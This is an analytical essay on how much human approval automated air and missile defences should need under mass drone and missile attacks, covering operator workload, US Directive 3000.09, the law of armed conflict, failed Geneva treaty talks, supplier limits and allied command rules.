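A crew can hold fire while it checks one doubtful track, but in a barrage it has to decide on the next track almost at once. Suppose a defence has to make 200 engagements in ten minutes, or one every three seconds. A person who needs 15 seconds to check a track and decide whether to fire can review 40 of them in that time, and the dispute over who should decide is mostly about the other 160.

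### What approval means for the other 160

One operator could approve all 200 shots by spending three seconds on each. That is long enough to press a button, but not to compare a track's height, speed and transponder reply. The records would show a human decision for every shot, although the software would have made nearly all of them.

The operator could instead check 40 tracks properly and let the system fire at the rest. Suppose two of the 200 tracks are friendly aircraft that the software has marked as hostile. An operator who picks the 40 at random has a 64% chance of missing both. Checking the 40 that the software ranks as most doubtful could catch both, but only if the software can tell which tracks are doubtful. A misaligned radar, like the one near Tehran in 2020, can produce a wrong track that looks normal.

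Another option is to add operators. At 15 seconds each, 200 checks take 50 minutes, so five operators could finish in ten minutes if the engagements came evenly and no two people checked the same track. A country defending its capital can afford five operators. But attackers try to make their weapons arrive together. If 100 of the 200 engagements fell within one minute, the defence would need 25 operators for that minute.

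### The case for letting the system fire

In August 2025, as head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey said he wanted future defences to identify each threat and "auto-select the right interceptor", according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He thought the military had no choice but to go further in that direction. Defense One took him to mean that the systems must be trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. But the words it quotes cover only the choice of interceptor, so a person could still give the order to fire. Gainey also thought that more sensors, intelligence and people would matter more than autonomy alone.

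The argument for delegating the decision to a machine has three premises: people don't have enough time to decide, most of the targets are uncrewed, and delay kills people on the ground. All three are true of some attacks.

Crews are short of time against ballistic missiles and against cruise missiles that arrive in large groups. They are less clearly short of time against a propeller drone that comes into view 13 minutes away, because they can check the tracks of slow drones while the drones are still out of range.

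Most of the targets are unmanned, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun has long fired at fast incoming objects without waiting for human approval. But drones share the sky with crewed aircraft, including the fighters sent up to shoot them down, so even if 199 of 200 targets are unmanned, the remaining shot can kill a crew. Both US friendly-fire losses of 2026 happened around Iranian drone attacks.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths delay could cause. On 20 November 2026, Ukraine failed to stop 53 Russian drones and missiles, and attacks across the country killed 12 people in about a day, or roughly 0.2 deaths per weapon that got through. Suppose 200 such weapons attack, the defence has time for only one shot at each, and each shot has a kill probability of 0.8.

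| Who approves the shots | Shots fired | Weapons that get through | Deaths on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, 15 seconds each | 40 | 168 | 34 |
| Five operators, engagements evenly spread | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Nobody; the system fires | 200 | 40 | 8 |

Automatic fire saves about 26 more lives per attack than one operator does. Shooting down an airliner with 150 people aboard in about one attack in six would cancel that benefit. Automatic fire saves no more lives than five operators who can keep up, so it does worse than them if it shoots down any friendly aircraft that they would have spared. The case for delegation therefore depends heavily on staffing and on how close together the incoming weapons arrive. Shooting down another country's airliner could also widen the war.

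Interceptions can also hurt people underneath, because wreckage from the drone and the interceptor falls, sometimes with an unexploded warhead. Defense One notes that this is much less of a concern for a ship in open water. Over a city, it may be better to wait ten seconds until a drone has passed a housing estate. The standard assignment formula can't account for this benefit of waiting, because it includes only the harm from targets that get through. Engineers could add a penalty for falling wreckage, but someone would have to decide how large it should be.

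People also worry that a system trusted to act against drones will end up with wider authority. The US Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, a vehicle-mounted defence that can jam a drone, launch a Stinger missile or fire a 30 mm cannon. In March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to make MADIS more autonomous. A Stinger can bring down a helicopter as well as a drone, so permission to jam automatically shouldn't extend to launching missiles automatically.

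### Dividing the decision

Commanders can allow automatic fire for certain places, times and target types, and require an operator's approval for everything else. For example, they could keep friendly aircraft out of the low airspace around a power station from midnight to 4 a.m. and let the guns there fire at anything that enters. If rules like this cover 160 of the 200 engagements, one operator can check the other 40. But friendly fighters can't chase drones through the closed zone, and a damaged jet may stray into it and be fired on.

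A stricter rule allows automatic fire only at tracks that cannot be crewed aircraft. It works best for ballistic missiles, which also leave the least time to decide. The defaults in the table are suggestions based on the earlier timings, not any country's policy.

| Track | Could it be a crewed aircraft? | Time in the earlier examples | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | No, if the track is right | 20 seconds in the last stretch | Automatic fire under supervision |
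| Cruise missile | Yes, a low, fast fighter | 100 seconds | Automatic fire only where no friendly aircraft may fly |
| Jet drone | Yes | About 4 min 30 s | A person approves, unless a camera confirms a drone |
| Propeller drone | Yes, a light aircraft | About 13 minutes | A person approves, if necessary for a whole group at once |

The rule for firing should require several seconds of consistent tracking or agreement from a second sensor, because the track can be wrong. In 2003, a Patriot system misclassified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

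People could also set the priorities and reserves while the software chooses the individual shots. Software is better at comparing plans, while people know when the commander's aims have changed. A commander might order the system to keep 20 interceptors back and revise the number every few minutes. However, an operator who misjudges 1% of 200 shots makes two mistakes, while one bad setting can affect all 200. Crews should therefore test their settings on simulated attacks first.

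A supervisor with a stop button can end a run of mistaken shots but will rarely prevent the first. If the system fires every three seconds and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake and react, the system will fire about five more shots before it stops. It could help by switching back to requiring human approval as soon as its identification equipment or data link fails.

### The Pentagon's exception for mass attacks

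US policy has treated this kind of defence as a special case since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive has never required a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

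Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. Human-supervised systems can skip this review if they defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Department of Defense has widened this exception since first writing it.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Anything except humans | "Materiel" targets, meaning equipment |
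| Defence of bases | Bases with people in them | The same, including by weapons located elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of vehicles and ships with crews | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and ships | Not in the exception | Included when they are on operations |

Neither version clearly excludes crewed aircraft. A bomber is equipment, even though people are inside it.

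The exception removes only the senior review. The military must still test the system realistically, train its operators and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The controls must give operators clear feedback on the system's status, which a crew needs when its identification equipment fails. If the system can't finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator.

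The exception depends on how the military uses a weapon, not on which software runs it. Other autonomous weapons need a new senior review if their algorithm changes substantially. A base defence system could replace its fixed rules with a learned model and stay within the exception, leaving ordinary testing to catch any problems. That seems too lenient, because a learned model can fail in ways that a reviewer couldn't find by reading the old rules.

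Golden Dome would be harder to fit under the exception for "local defense", because it is a national shield with interceptors in orbit. To run it automatically, the Pentagon might need the full review, a new exception or a waiver. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense liked it better, partly because it clarified the process without adding major limits. They disagreed about whether the lack of new limits was a fault.

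The directive may soon change or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but there is no clear public sign of a new version, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers a rushed update could pose to US forces and their allies. He asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement. The pressure for speed has continued. In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone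 guidance*).

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software linking sensors to target selection should count as a weapon system in its own right, a change that would directly affect battle management software. At present the directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so developers could argue that it doesn't cover a program that only recommends assignments. If a crew has three seconds to consider each recommendation, such a program has nearly as much influence as one that fires.

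### Defensive fire and the law of armed conflict

Defenders have to obey the law of armed conflict too. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an enemy "whether in offence or in defence". The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows forces to fire only at military targets. An attack drone is plainly one, but the rule is harder to apply to a track that might be an airliner. The rule of precaution requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time available. A 15-second check is feasible for a drone 13 minutes away, but perhaps not for a missile that is within the battery's range for only 20 seconds. Automatic fire from the same battery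 could therefore be lawful against the missile but hard to justify against the drone.

Many precautions are also feasible hours before an attack, such as closing airspace to airliners and repairing identification equipment. A commander who neglected them could hardly use the shortage of time as an excuse. The rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, also covers harm from falling wreckage.

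In the US Air Force, planners turn a commander's aims into rules of engagement and are responsible for their legality. Pilots and other operators verify targets and choose weapons within those rules. In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, Hurley (2026) suggests letting AI help identify an aircraft while only humans declare it hostile and clear the shot. He is an F-15 pilot writing about uncrewed jets that fly with fighters. Applying his rule to every track in a barrage would bring back the problem of the 160 unchecked shots. But planners could declare a narrow category hostile in advance, such as ballistic missiles on course for a city, and take responsibility for that decision.

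### No treaty from Geneva

In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The talks failed because of US and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

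More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal status open.

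A treaty on autonomous weapons could still allow automatic air defence. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on targets, area and duration. A supervised battery firing at ballistic missiles could probably meet those conditions, but one that relied on a learned model whose behaviour its operators couldn't predict might not.

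### Can a supplier set limits?

AI companies have also tried to restrict how armed forces use their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

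A ban on use in fully autonomous weapons might not apply to most missile defence, because a battery that a person supervises and can stop isn't fully autonomous in the usual sense. But the terms don't have a settled meaning, and Tan notes that the directive's definitions came up in the dispute. A language model is a poor choice for assigning interceptors, so a supplier's limits would affect a battery only if its designers had used one somewhere in the decision to fire.

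NSPM-11 goes further than the contract dispute by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as ending contracts with companies that wish to limit government use. The text is a little narrower, since it applies to companies that repeatedly act against the policy and allows temporary exceptions.

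The government has good reason for this rule in air defence, because a supplier that could switch off a battery's software during an attack would endanger everyone the battery protects. But the rule also prevents a supplier that finds a serious fault from withdrawing the software on its own. Suppliers therefore need a quick way to report faults, and someone in government needs the authority to approve a fix overnight.

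### Who answers for a wrong shot?

A state is responsible for what its forces do, whether a person or a program chose the target. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

Deciding who should answer for a mistake is harder. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care. NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties rather than mistaken shots. Hurley argues that humans stay responsible however many layers of software lie between them and the weapon. He also warns that operators may suffer lasting distress over a machine's actions.

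An operator with three seconds per shot has little chance to prevent a mistake, so it makes more sense to ask who could have prevented it than to blame the operator just because they were in the room.

| Cause of the wrong shot | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An automatic-fire rule that was too broad | The officers who wrote and approved it |
| A known equipment fault that the crew hadn't heard about | The people who knew and their commanders |
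| A classifier that nobody had tested on that kind of aircraft | The developer and the officials who accepted it |
| More approvals than one person could check | The commander who chose the crew size and the mode |
| A clear warning that the operator ignored | The operator |

Several of these may apply to one shot. Finding out which ones do requires a record of the settings, the labels, the software's confidence and every change people made. The Vincennes investigators relied on data that Aegis had recorded. The directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit, but an ally or a victim's family may never see the records.

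### Allies with different rules

Allies can share one network and still disagree about who may fire. Isler lists national control over engagements among the main obstacles to a joint defence. Some countries may also forbid others to use their radar data for strikes on enemy launchers, even if they share it freely for defence. He recommends that allies agree before a war on who can authorise which actions, and build each country's restrictions into the network.

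The assignment software must also account for these rules. Suppose one country lets its launcher fire automatically, with a kill probability of 0.6. Its ally has a better-placed launcher with a kill probability of 0.8, but a person must approve each shot. If approval arrives in time for only half the shots, the ally's launcher has a 0.4 chance of a kill, yet software that ignored the approval rule would still choose it. The ally's launcher is the better choice only if approval arrives in time for more than three-quarters of the shots.

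Sharing tracks also divides responsibility. One country's radar might mislabel an airliner, and another country's battery might automatically fire at it without anyone there seeing the original data. A cautious ally could accept foreign tracks as warnings but require its own sensor or operator to confirm the target before firing. That would give up part of the benefit of a shared network, mainly against low-flying cruise missiles that only the distant radar can detect.

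Isler suggests starting with shared warnings and tracks, then practising joint command in peacetime, and later connecting the weapons in a small area. Going slowly would also give allies time to find out where their rules conflict. Gallego warned that friendly fire or harm to allies could lead to the United States losing the right to use bases in other countries or fly over them. Losing a base, with its radars and launchers, could weaken the defence more than waiting 15 seconds for an ally's approval.
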